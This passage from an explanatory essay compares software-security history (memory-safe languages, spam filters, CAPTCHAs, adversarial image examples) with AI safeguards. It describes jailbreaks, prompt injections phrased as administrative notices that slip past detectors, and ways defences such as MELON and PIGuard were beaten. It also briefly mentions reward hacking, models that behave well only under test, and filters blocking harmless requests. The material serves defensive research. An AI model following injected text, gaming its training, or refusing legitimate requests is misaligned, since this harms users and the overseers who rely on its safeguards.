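Google uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, which means that half the flaws are gone after about 21 months. Five-year-old code would then have about one-seventh as many flaws per line as new code (e⁻² ≈ 14%), or a little under a third with the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software. Most of the danger is therefore in recent code, so a team that writes its new code in a safe language gets most of the benefit early. In Google's simulation, the number of memory flaws fell sharply even while the amount of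 unsafe code was still growing.

Memory-safety flaws in Android similarly fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024), so the share did not fall simply because other flaws became more common. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the share was below 20% for the first time.

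Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android had about five million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. An estimate based on one flaw is uncertain, and people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. But even with five known flaws, the Rust code's rate would have been about a thousand times lower.

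The one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image decoder, and Google found it before release. It wouldn't have been exploitable on most Android phones, because their memory allocator surrounds large pieces of data with inaccessible memory. The overflow therefore caused a crash instead of silent corruption. This older kind of defence limits what an attacker can do with a mistake rather than preventing the mistake.

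Rust also seems to save developers time. Android's developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust. Some of that may reflect which teams and projects chose Rust. If the savings hold up, they help to explain why this defence spread when complete checking for C, which made every program slower, did not.

The protection still depends on whoever writes the unsafe code. In November 2026, Microsoft's Yechan Bae described memory-safety bugs that a team using AI tools had found in Rust's own standard libraries, including some that ordinary "safe" code could trigger. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) traces the bugs to misplaced trust in unsafe code.

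### AI made the search cheaper for both sides

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) analyses disclosure and exploitation statistics and finds that AI has measurably changed how fast people find and exploit software flaws, as well as the types they find. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells AI bug-finding, reports tests of publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs scripts. In an early attempt, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. A model found it for $43 in July, and another found it in September for about $4, in 13 minutes. Xint tested only this flaw, however, and already knew it was there. Searching a whole browser for unknown flaws takes more work, and turning a flaw into a working attack takes more still.

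AI can also help attackers combine flaws. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to combine three flaws into a full attack on Chrome that could run code on the underlying Windows machine. This took six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). The layered defences still forced the attacker to find several flaws, but each had become easier to get.

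Defenders have the same tools and can use them before they release software. Google has fixed all three flaws that XBOW found, and Android's November 2026 update fixed more than 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). But a fix protects people only once it reaches their devices, and attackers can exploit the flaw until then.

The effect on exploit prices is unclear. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) calls the future of the market one of the most hotly debated topics in the business. A glut could push prices down, as it did for iPhone exploits in 2019. But if defenders find the same flaws sooner, each exploit will stop working sooner, and buyers who want lasting access will have to keep paying for new ones.

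### Are jailbreaks like memory flaws?

In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (January 2025), Williams-King, Le and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the history of computer security. They compare prompt injection to memory corruption, the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, and safety training to the security that engineers added to internet routing later. They liken reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, to network operators announcing false routes, and a model that behaves well only under test to malware that stays inactive on an analyst's machine. They also compare the control of very capable AI to critical software such as NASA's, which needs mathematical guarantees. They predict that attackers will keep winning until defences become more principled.

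They compare prompt injection to memory corruption because both exploit a missing boundary between data and instructions. They mostly mean users who override a developer's system prompt, but the argument also applies to instructions in a stranger's email. They say that a one-line request to disregard earlier instructions defeated any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. "Any" is probably too strong, since they cite only an encyclopaedia of internet memes and a news story. But paid attackers in OpenAI's own instruction-hierarchy tests showed that the underlying weakness is real.

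The history of memory corruption suggests that separating data from instructions would not be enough to protect AI agents. Non-executable memory made the processor refuse to run data as instructions, so attackers used data to steer the program's legitimate code instead. Similarly, an AI agent that ignored every instruction in its email could still be misled by false information. If the user has asked it to pay this month's bills, a forged invoice with a false account number is enough to misdirect a payment.

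Rust's approach is also hard to apply to AI safeguards. Its compiler can reject a bad program, and the finished program can check every position it uses in a list, because "outside the list" has an exact meaning. Ordinary language has no exact rule for separating harmless requests from harmful ones. The rule that text from a tool carries no authority is clearer, but a model follows it only as a learned habit.

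The comparison between jailbreaks and zero-days is mostly about resources. Williams-King and colleagues argue that a defender can't stay ahead if new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences, and they thought this was true of language models. Bloggers kept lists of working jailbreaks, other models could write new ones, and a 2024 study of nine attacks and four defences had found the defences generally ineffective. Their view was fair in early 2025, but the balance has since shifted towards defenders for at least some kinds of misuse, judging by how much longer the UK's AI Security Institute has needed to develop some of its jailbreaks.

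Fixing a jailbreak is also different from fixing a software flaw. The overflow in the PIN program comes from one line, and a programmer can correct that line and show that the same attack no longer works. A model has no such line, so its developer can instead train it on the jailbreak or add a filter. Either should make the model resist that attack and similar ones more often, but a reworded version may still succeed. Further training can also make a model worse at other tasks, as OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training made GPT-5-Mini somewhat worse at ordinary chat.

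The developer of a hosted model has two advantages over a phone maker. A phone may go months without an update, and Android usually gives the companies that build on it 90 days to fix a flaw. When a developer changes a filter on its own servers, every user gets the new one at once. Attackers also have to test jailbreaks on those servers, where the developer can see the attempts, while someone looking for phone exploits can work on a phone at home. But some jailbreaks work on several models, so an attacker can practise privately on an open-weight model first, and the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

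For a principled defence, Williams-King and colleagues point to proposals for AI systems with mathematical guarantees. They acknowledge that the important guarantees would concern things like human intentions, which are hard to formalise. Proof-like reliability is expensive even for conventional software. They cite a 400,000-line NASA program, where spending of about $30 million a year cut bugs to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, or about four in total. At the usual rate of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines, it would have had between 6,000 and 20,000.

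Whether their prediction holds depends on what counts as winning. If one successful attack is enough, attackers won against C programs throughout the period Szekeres and colleagues surveyed, and they still win against phones. But most criminals can't afford a takeover that costs millions of dollars, and defenders could get that kind of protection without waiting for Rust. High cost protects much less against a government that can pay, or against any attack that becomes cheap to copy once somebody has found it.

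## Spam and CAPTCHAs: where imperfect filters were good enough

Getting past a spam filter requires far less effort than taking over a phone. Spammers can sometimes do it by changing a few words, and they have adapted this way for decades. People still use email, though, and filters are a large part of the reason. Spam is therefore the main counterexample to the idea that a filter is worthless once attackers learn to get around it.

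### How a statistical filter scores a message

Early spam filters followed rules written by hand. SpamAssassin, an ambitious example, compared each email with hundreds of patterns and added up points for the ones that matched. According to the technology site 150sec, spammers beat such rules within days by misspelling words and switching servers. In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham proposed in his essay "A Plan for Spam" that filters learn from each user's own mail instead.

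Graham's proposal used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then multiplies the ratios:

odds of spam = (spam ÷ legitimate mail overall) × (frequency of word 1 in spam ÷ its frequency in legitimate mail) × (the same for word 2) × …

The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of each other, which they aren't, but it works well anyway. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a message contains "pharmacy", which is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "discount", which is 6 times as common. The odds that the message is spam are 1 × 50 × 6, or 300 to 1. The threshold for blocking depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a legitimate message is 20 times as bad as receiving a spam message, the filter should block anything with odds above 20 to 1, so it blocks this one.

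The spammer can respond by adding words from ordinary correspondence. If "meeting" is 10 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and "attached" is 5 times as common, adding both cuts the odds that the message is spam to 6 to 1, and it gets through with its advertisement unchanged.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave what they believed was the first systematic treatment of this contest. In their model, every change to a message costs the spammer something, for instance because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer finds the cheapest changes that get the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. The filter's owner can calculate the same changes and adjust the filter to account for them. In tests on spam, the adjusted filter could greatly outperform ordinary naive Bayes. However, the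 model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't expect the adjustment. Dalvi and colleagues say little about what happens when the two sides keep responding to each other.

Real spammers don't know a filter's word counts. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how an attacker could make up for this by sending test messages and seeing which were blocked. They needed what they considered a reasonable number of tests to evade filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In separate work on "good word" attacks, they found that an attacker with no feedback could still get half of the blocked spam past either of two kinds of statistical filter by adding words.

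Whether adding words to spam helps it pass a filter depends on which words the spammer chooses. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that random or merely common words did not work against naive Bayes in Lowd and Meek's tests. This makes sense because a word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail has a ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds that a message is spam.

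Virus Bulletin also describes a proposal to give less weight to words an attacker could easily guess and more to words from each person's own vocabulary. The name of a colleague's project would then work a little like a cryptographic key, since a spammer might discover it for one person but would be very unlikely to do so for a million. A chatbot's filter is usually the same for every user, so an attacker who finds a way past it on one account can use the same method on others.

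### What 350 million messages earned

To find out how much spam earns, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. The team ran eight of the machines that relayed these orders and altered the links in some of the spam, so that anyone who clicked reached the team's copy of the advertised pharmacy site. Storm would have sent the messages anyway. The copy showed an error at checkout, so nobody paid, and the team counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

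| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days.

The team also had Storm send its messages to test accounts. Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo let in about one in 58,000, and Hotmail let in none. A commercial filter at the team's own university let in about one in 760. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filtering. These figures cover a single campaign and don't measure how much legitimate mail the filters wrongly removed.

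Sending in bulk helped blacklist operators identify Storm's computers. These operators set up email addresses just to catch spam, and list any computer that sends mail to them. Of the infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such blacklist. Most of those were on it before the team saw them receive orders to send spam. For those added later, the median delay was an hour and a half.

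None of this drove Storm out of business. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network and that the whole pharmacy campaign took in around $7,000 a day. They also argue that filters had led spammers to send more, and cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day. Filters were therefore much better at keeping spam out of inboxes than at reducing how much spammers sent.

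### A break-even calculation

The pharmacy campaign needed about 12.4 million messages for each sale. The average sale was worth $98, of which a spammer working on commission would keep about $49. Firms that sent spam for others charged a little under $80 per million messages, so sending enough messages to make one sale would have cost about $990. Hiring such a firm would have lost money, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves, on computers they had already infected.

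Suppose that sending costs such an owner $1 per million messages, and that mail providers add a new filter on top of the existing ones. The cost of each sale is then

c ÷ (r × (1 − b)),

where c is the cost of sending one message, r is the chance that a message leads to a sale without the new filter, and b is the share of the remaining spam that the new filter blocks.

| Share the new filter blocks | Messages per sale | Sending cost per sale | Result per sale |
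|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.4 million | $12 | $36 profit |
| 50% | 24.8 million | $25 | $24 profit |
| 90% | 124 million | $124 | $75 loss |
| 99% | 1.24 billion | $1,241 | $1,193 loss |

The 99% filter multiplies the cost of a sale by 100 and ends the business, even though one message in 100 still gets past it. Small improvements matter at this level because going from 98% to 99% halves the spam that gets through, which doubles the cost of a sale.

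A spammer who could send a million messages for one cent would still make money against the 99% filter. The calculation also assumes that the filter protects everyone. If a tenth of addresses don't have it, about 11% of messages still get through, and the cost of a sale rises ninefold instead of a hundredfold. A spammer who knew which addresses were unfiltered could write only to them. Each sale would then cost no more than it did before the filter, though the spammer would have only a tenth of the customers.

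The dollar figures are only an illustration, because they rest on 28 sales and an assumed sending cost. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

### Three banks

A spammer who gets past the filters still has to collect the customer's money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and used software to visit the sites behind them and group the shops selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales programmes. Most of these programmes handled payment and delivery for the spammers who advertised them.

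The team then attempted 120 purchases. Card records for the 76 that were authorised showed which bank collected the money for the seller. There were only 13 such banks. Weighted by the amount of spam, three of them handled payment for more than 95% of the goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60%. These shares assume that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which was true of the purchases with two exceptions.

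A concentrated service is a good target only if spammers can't easily replace it. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a spammer could buy a new domain elsewhere for under a dollar. Banks were harder to replace, because opening a new account to take card payments took days or weeks and few banks knowingly accepted this kind of business. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

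"Click Trajectories", a 2011 paper on the business of spam, proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that handled sales of spam-advertised goods. If sellers switched banks, a few test purchases would identify the new one sooner than they could arrange another. The researchers hadn't tried this and expected political resistance, though American card issuers already faced similar restrictions on some online gambling payments. Spammers couldn't evade the measure by rewording their messages, because it didn't depend on recognising messages as spam.

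### CAPTCHAs as a small fee

Spammers can also send from free webmail accounts, which they need in large numbers. To stop programs from opening accounts, many sites ask applicants to solve a CAPTCHA, typically a picture of distorted letters that people can read but software can't.

At first, CAPTCHAs gave defenders an advantage over programs written to solve them. Defenders usually have to recognise new variants that attackers create, but Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues point out in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that here the site creates the variants and the attacker's program has to recognise them. The team tested a program written to beat reCAPTCHA, a widely used service. It solved 30% of puzzles from early 2008 and 18% from late 2009, and then reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles again.

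Hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs was cheaper than writing software to do it. A program that cost $10,000 to write would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it saved money over workers paid 50 cents per 1,000. Competition cut typical wages from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010. When the security company F5 tried the work for a service called 2Captcha, it earned about 40 cents per 1,000, which it calculated would come to $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

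Motoyama and colleagues sent CAPTCHAs from 25 popular sites and from reCAPTCHA to eight paid solving services. Seven of the services got 86% to 89% right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The services also adapted to new puzzles. About five weeks after Microsoft began using a CAPTCHA that asked people to tell cats from dogs, one service offered to solve it for twice the service's normal price.

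A CAPTCHA had been a test of whether the applicant was human. It now amounted to a fee of about a tenth of a cent, since the cheapest services charged $1 per 1,000. Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain an ineffective way to prevent automated sign-ups for as long as people were willing to do this work for pennies. Motoyama and colleagues agree that CAPTCHAs don't prevent automated sign-ups, but they think the fee is still useful. From the Storm study, they put the income from one spam message at about $0.00001. An account that costs $0.001 to open therefore breaks even after

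$0.001 ÷ $0.00001 = 100 messages.

If the mail provider closes the account before then, the spammer loses money. Webmail spam probably reached more inboxes than Storm's did, so the true number may have been lower. The provider can also reserve more intrusive checks, such as a code sent by text message, for suspicious-looking sign-ups. Google was already doing this, and Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per 1,000, had become hard to buy at any price.

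Governments might try to raise the fee by going after the solving services. Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* points out that it isn't clear this would work, and a higher price would also put off some legitimate customers.

General-purpose AI models that can read images push down the fee for solving CAPTCHAs. In 2010, software was less competitive than hired workers partly because each new puzzle needed a new program, but a general-purpose model doesn't need one. If solving 1,000 puzzles cost 10 cents, the spammer in the example would break even on the account after 10 messages, so the provider would have to catch them ten times as fast.

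### Which misuse of AI resembles spam

Advertising spam was unusually well suited to filtering. Spammers needed to send millions of messages to earn anything, and each sale brought in little. Mail providers could compare the messages that passed through them, and the few that reached an inbox did little harm.

Even Storm's other campaigns fit this description less well. They invited people to open a greeting card that was really a program that would infect their computers. In the larger of these campaigns, about one message in 265,000 led someone to run the harmless program that Kanich and colleagues had substituted for the real one. The researchers estimated that the real program could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day to the network. A message that got through could therefore do more damage than an advertisement and give Storm another computer to send from.

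Bulk fraud written by a language model is much like spam. The fraudster still has to deliver the messages and collect the money, so mail providers and banks can try to stop the fraud whichever model wrote the text. The model's developer is in a weaker position because it sees only its own customers' requests. Its filter can't raise the fraudster's costs by much more than the cost of switching to another model, such as an open-weight one. Language models may also make filtering harder for mail providers. The Storm botnet already varied its messages automatically to evade filters, and a language model can write a different, fluent message to every recipient.

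But some fraud needs only one success. If a criminal uses a model to impersonate a company's director and persuade one accountant to make a large transfer, a filter that stops 99% of such messages leaves a risk the company may not accept.

Mass propaganda needs volume too. A single post is unlikely to change many minds, so a filter that misses one does little harm. Social networks can see the posts and the accounts behind them, and even a small cost per account adds up for someone who needs thousands. But the break-even calculation is less useful here, because a government can run a campaign at a loss for years and has no customers whose payments a bank could refuse. A good filter would reduce the number of people a given budget reaches, but it probably wouldn't end the campaign.

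The reasoning fails most clearly when someone wants help with a weapon. Suppose they need the answer to one dangerous question, and each rewording has a 1% chance of getting past the filter. On average they need 100 attempts, which takes less than two hours at a minute each. The filter has multiplied the work by 100, as it did for the spammer. But the spammer has to repeat that work for every sale, while this person needs only one answer, which could do enormous harm.

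The filter works better if the attacker needs many answers to build the weapon, as OpenAI assumes. Unless the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, getting answers to fifty questions would take about 5,000 attempts, which gives the developer far more chances to notice the account.

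## Published defences retested: from image classifiers to language models

The break-even calculation for spam depends on the chance that a message gets past the filter. For AI safeguards, that figure usually comes from the people who built the safeguard, using attacks they chose themselves. Since at least 2017, other researchers have retested published defences with attacks designed to beat them, and most of the defences have proved weaker than first reported. These retests go back furthest for programs that label photographs.

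### How small changes fool an image classifier

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "truck" or "cat". In 2013 two groups of researchers showed that an attacker can make a neural network return the wrong label by changing a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

Tiny changes are enough because there are so many numbers to change. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every number by 0.03, always in the direction that hurts, the total moves by

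3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.02, so the attacker's advantage comes from knowing whether to raise or lower each number.

Real networks are more complicated, but anyone with full access to one can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each number would affect the network's error. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps:

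xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))).

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, L the network's error, ∇L its gradient and α the size of a step. The function Π returns any colour value that has moved too far from its original to the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 256 levels.

### Three rounds of broken defences

Researchers first tried to build networks that labelled such pictures correctly. When that mostly failed, they built detectors to recognise and reject the altered pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten of these detectors. Two of the ten, networks trained to tell altered pictures of handwritten digits from normal ones, caught 98% or more of attacks that took no account of the detector.

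Carlini and Wagner then treated each classifier and its detector as a single network with one extra label, "attack", and ran the usual attack on the combination. The attack succeeded every time, and the pictures needed only about 10% more alteration than before. Of the ten detectors, five added no protection against attacks tailored to them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Keeping a detector secret didn't protect it either, because an attacker who knew how its developers had trained it could train a similar one, make pictures that fooled it, and use the same pictures on the original.

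A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked largely by making the gradient useless to attackers. For example, a defence might clean up each picture with a procedure that has no usable gradient. The network still makes the same mistakes, but an attacker can no longer follow the gradient to find them.

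Athalye and colleagues found ways to get a usable gradient despite these defences. A cleaning procedure that works properly leaves the picture almost unchanged, so the attacker can run it as normal but ignore it when calculating the gradient. If a defence makes random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. With four of the defences, the network labelled none of the attacked pictures correctly.

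Researchers acted on this criticism, and by 2020 nearly all defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, in most cases reducing the network's accuracy to that of an undefended one. They chose the 13 to cover a variety of ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for all defences, but they didn't choose them for being weak. When they contacted the defences' developers, all but one group accepted that the attacks worked, and the remaining group didn't reply.

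Most of the original tests were adaptive in name only. Researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had their attack maximise a quantity that could rise without the network making a mistake. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

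Testing a defence is difficult partly because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Someone who has spent months on a defence may also stop looking for a working attack too early.

### Training against fresh attacks

One of the nine defences from 2018 stood up to the retest. Its developers, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Others had tried this before, usually with an attack that takes a single large step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which is a stronger attack. In their notation, training looks for network parameters θ that achieve

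min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a picture, y its correct label and δ any permitted change. The inner part finds the worst change for the network as it currently is, and the outer part adjusts the network to handle it. The attack then starts again on the adjusted network.

Training on a fixed set of examples leaves out that last step. The network only has to learn those particular pictures, and once it has changed, they are no longer the ones it handles worst. Weak attacks cause a similar problem, even if the developer generates new examples throughout training. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the single-step attack, which produced such a narrow range of pictures that the networks learned to recognise them. Those networks had no resistance to an attack that took several smaller steps.

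The method also needs an attack that comes close to finding the worst permitted change. The team checked their attack by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but the network's error was about equally high in all of them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that no attack based on gradients would do much better.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of normal pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% under attack and found nothing to refute in the original claims. The best defence of its time therefore still failed on more than half the pictures under attack. It was also less accurate on normal pictures than the same kind of network with ordinary training, which reached about 95%, and it protected mainly against the kind of change it had trained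 on. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it works poorly for large models and still lowers accuracy on normal pictures. Like adversarial training, OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training used fresh attacks on the current version of the model.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers working on language models had forgotten most of this. Developers were testing their defences against fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or with general attack programs that they hadn't adapted to the defence being tested. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences and published the results at USENIX Security 2026.

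The defences fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text. RPO adds wording that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers separate from the model.
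- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, picking whichever seemed most likely to work on each defence. The first was a program that used gradients, as in the attacks on image classifiers. This works less well on text, because words can't change by tiny amounts. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt got a score and the team's software adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This model also received the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works. The third was a search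 program in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The team tested most of the prompt injection defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads text that an attacker has tampered with. The table shows results for the search program against Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where the defence is itself a trained model. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo.

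| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median tries when it succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
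| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and most of the other original papers had reported rates near zero. The remaining four defences did no better in other tests. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one its user had set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

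The static test was even less informative for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the model needed no defence and that all the defences were equally good. But the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

Spotlighting had the lowest of these figures, after making almost no difference on Gemini. The fall from 75% to 47% over 80 scenarios suggests some protection, although Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on prompting offer no more robustness than an undefended model. Part of the fall may be luck, since the search program's results varied a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have raised the success rate on GPT-5 Mini too.

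### Why the detectors missed the attacks

Many of the injections that got past the detectors read like company policy notices or administrative steps to complete before the user's own task. Workplaces produce a lot of genuine text like this, and a detector that examines only the text can't distinguish the genuine from the false. It would have to block many real notices to catch the false ones.

PIGuard was the hardest of the four detectors to beat, but a patient attacker would still have succeeded in 71% of scenarios. With PIGuard in place, the agent also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks. PromptGuard interfered with few ordinary tasks but missed nearly all attacks.

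Detectors for adversarial images had failed in a related way. Carlini and Wagner found that the features that seemed to distinguish these images came from particular attack methods, and attackers could avoid them. Developers similarly train injection detectors on known injections, which often contain an obvious attempt to override the user's instructions. An attacker can leave that out, because the model will often follow a politely worded administrative request without it.

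MELON doesn't depend on an injection's wording, so attackers needed a different way past it. The search program found injections that took effect during the user's real task but not during the harmless one. On one open-weight model, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about MELON, because some of its attempts happened to have this property. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the figure rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore helped the defender a little, but only against attackers who hadn't read the paper on MELON.

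### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the contest and the search program for 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the program.

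The contest's success rates for single attempts are harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped attackers. There was a prize for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who had found one probably kept submitting shorter versions, each of which counted as another success. MELON does seem to have made attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it.

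### What the attackers had in their favour

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten at all, and they gave the attacker advantages. The search program had access to each detector's confidence score, which most outsiders would not have. The attacker could also keep trying after repeatedly setting off the detector, whereas a real service might suspend the account.

The attack was allowed 800 tries, but the median success against Gemini took between 13 and 46, and the search rarely made progress after 100 or 200. PIGuard raised the median from 13 tries to 46 and stopped the attack altogether in 29% of scenarios. That is a real increase in effort, but a person could make 46 tries in an afternoon, and a program could make them much faster.

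The team mostly tested each defence on its own. They say their attacks also got past several detectors in combination, but they give no figures, and their tests don't settle how much a well-designed stack of safeguards adds. They also left out agents that settle on a plan before reading any outside text, because an injection can't change such a plan and would have failed in most of the scenarios. The 12 failures therefore aren't evidence against that approach, although it suits fewer tasks.

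Even after these results, Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. An earlier study had similar results. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection in 2025 and got past each of them more than half the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests relying on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where text came from.

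### Filters against jailbreaks that people already know

Studies of jailbreaks can also make attackers look too strong, because many test a model without the filters that a commercial chatbot usually has. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted a jailbreak as successful only if it also got past a filter on the request and a filter on the answer. They ran ten published attack methods on seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and checked the results with six filters.

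Nearly every attack method could be detected by at least one filter. One attack got harmful answers from the small open-weight model Mistral-7B 99% of the time, but LlamaGuard, a filter from Meta, flagged every one of its prompts. The prompts looked so odd that a person would have noticed them too. Methods that disguised their purpose better got past filters more often. One, which presents the request as a programming exercise, got past LlamaGuard 20% of the time and OpenAI's moderation filter 64% of the time in tests on Mistral. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which Xin and colleagues used as a filter, let through less than 5% of attacks in most cases.

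However, "at least one filter" is an easy standard to meet with six of them, particularly when one of the six blocks everything. PromptGuard caught almost all the jailbreaks, but it also flagged 100% of the harmless requests. (Nasr and colleagues tested a later version, which interfered much less.) The better filters made fewer mistakes:

| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
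|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 77% | 5% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

These error rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the team chose harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, such as a question about the history of bombs. They would still be a serious problem for a historian or a doctor. The filter with the best record against jailbreaks, o3, took about seven seconds and cost about a cent to check one exchange, which is a lot for a service that handles millions of exchanges a day.

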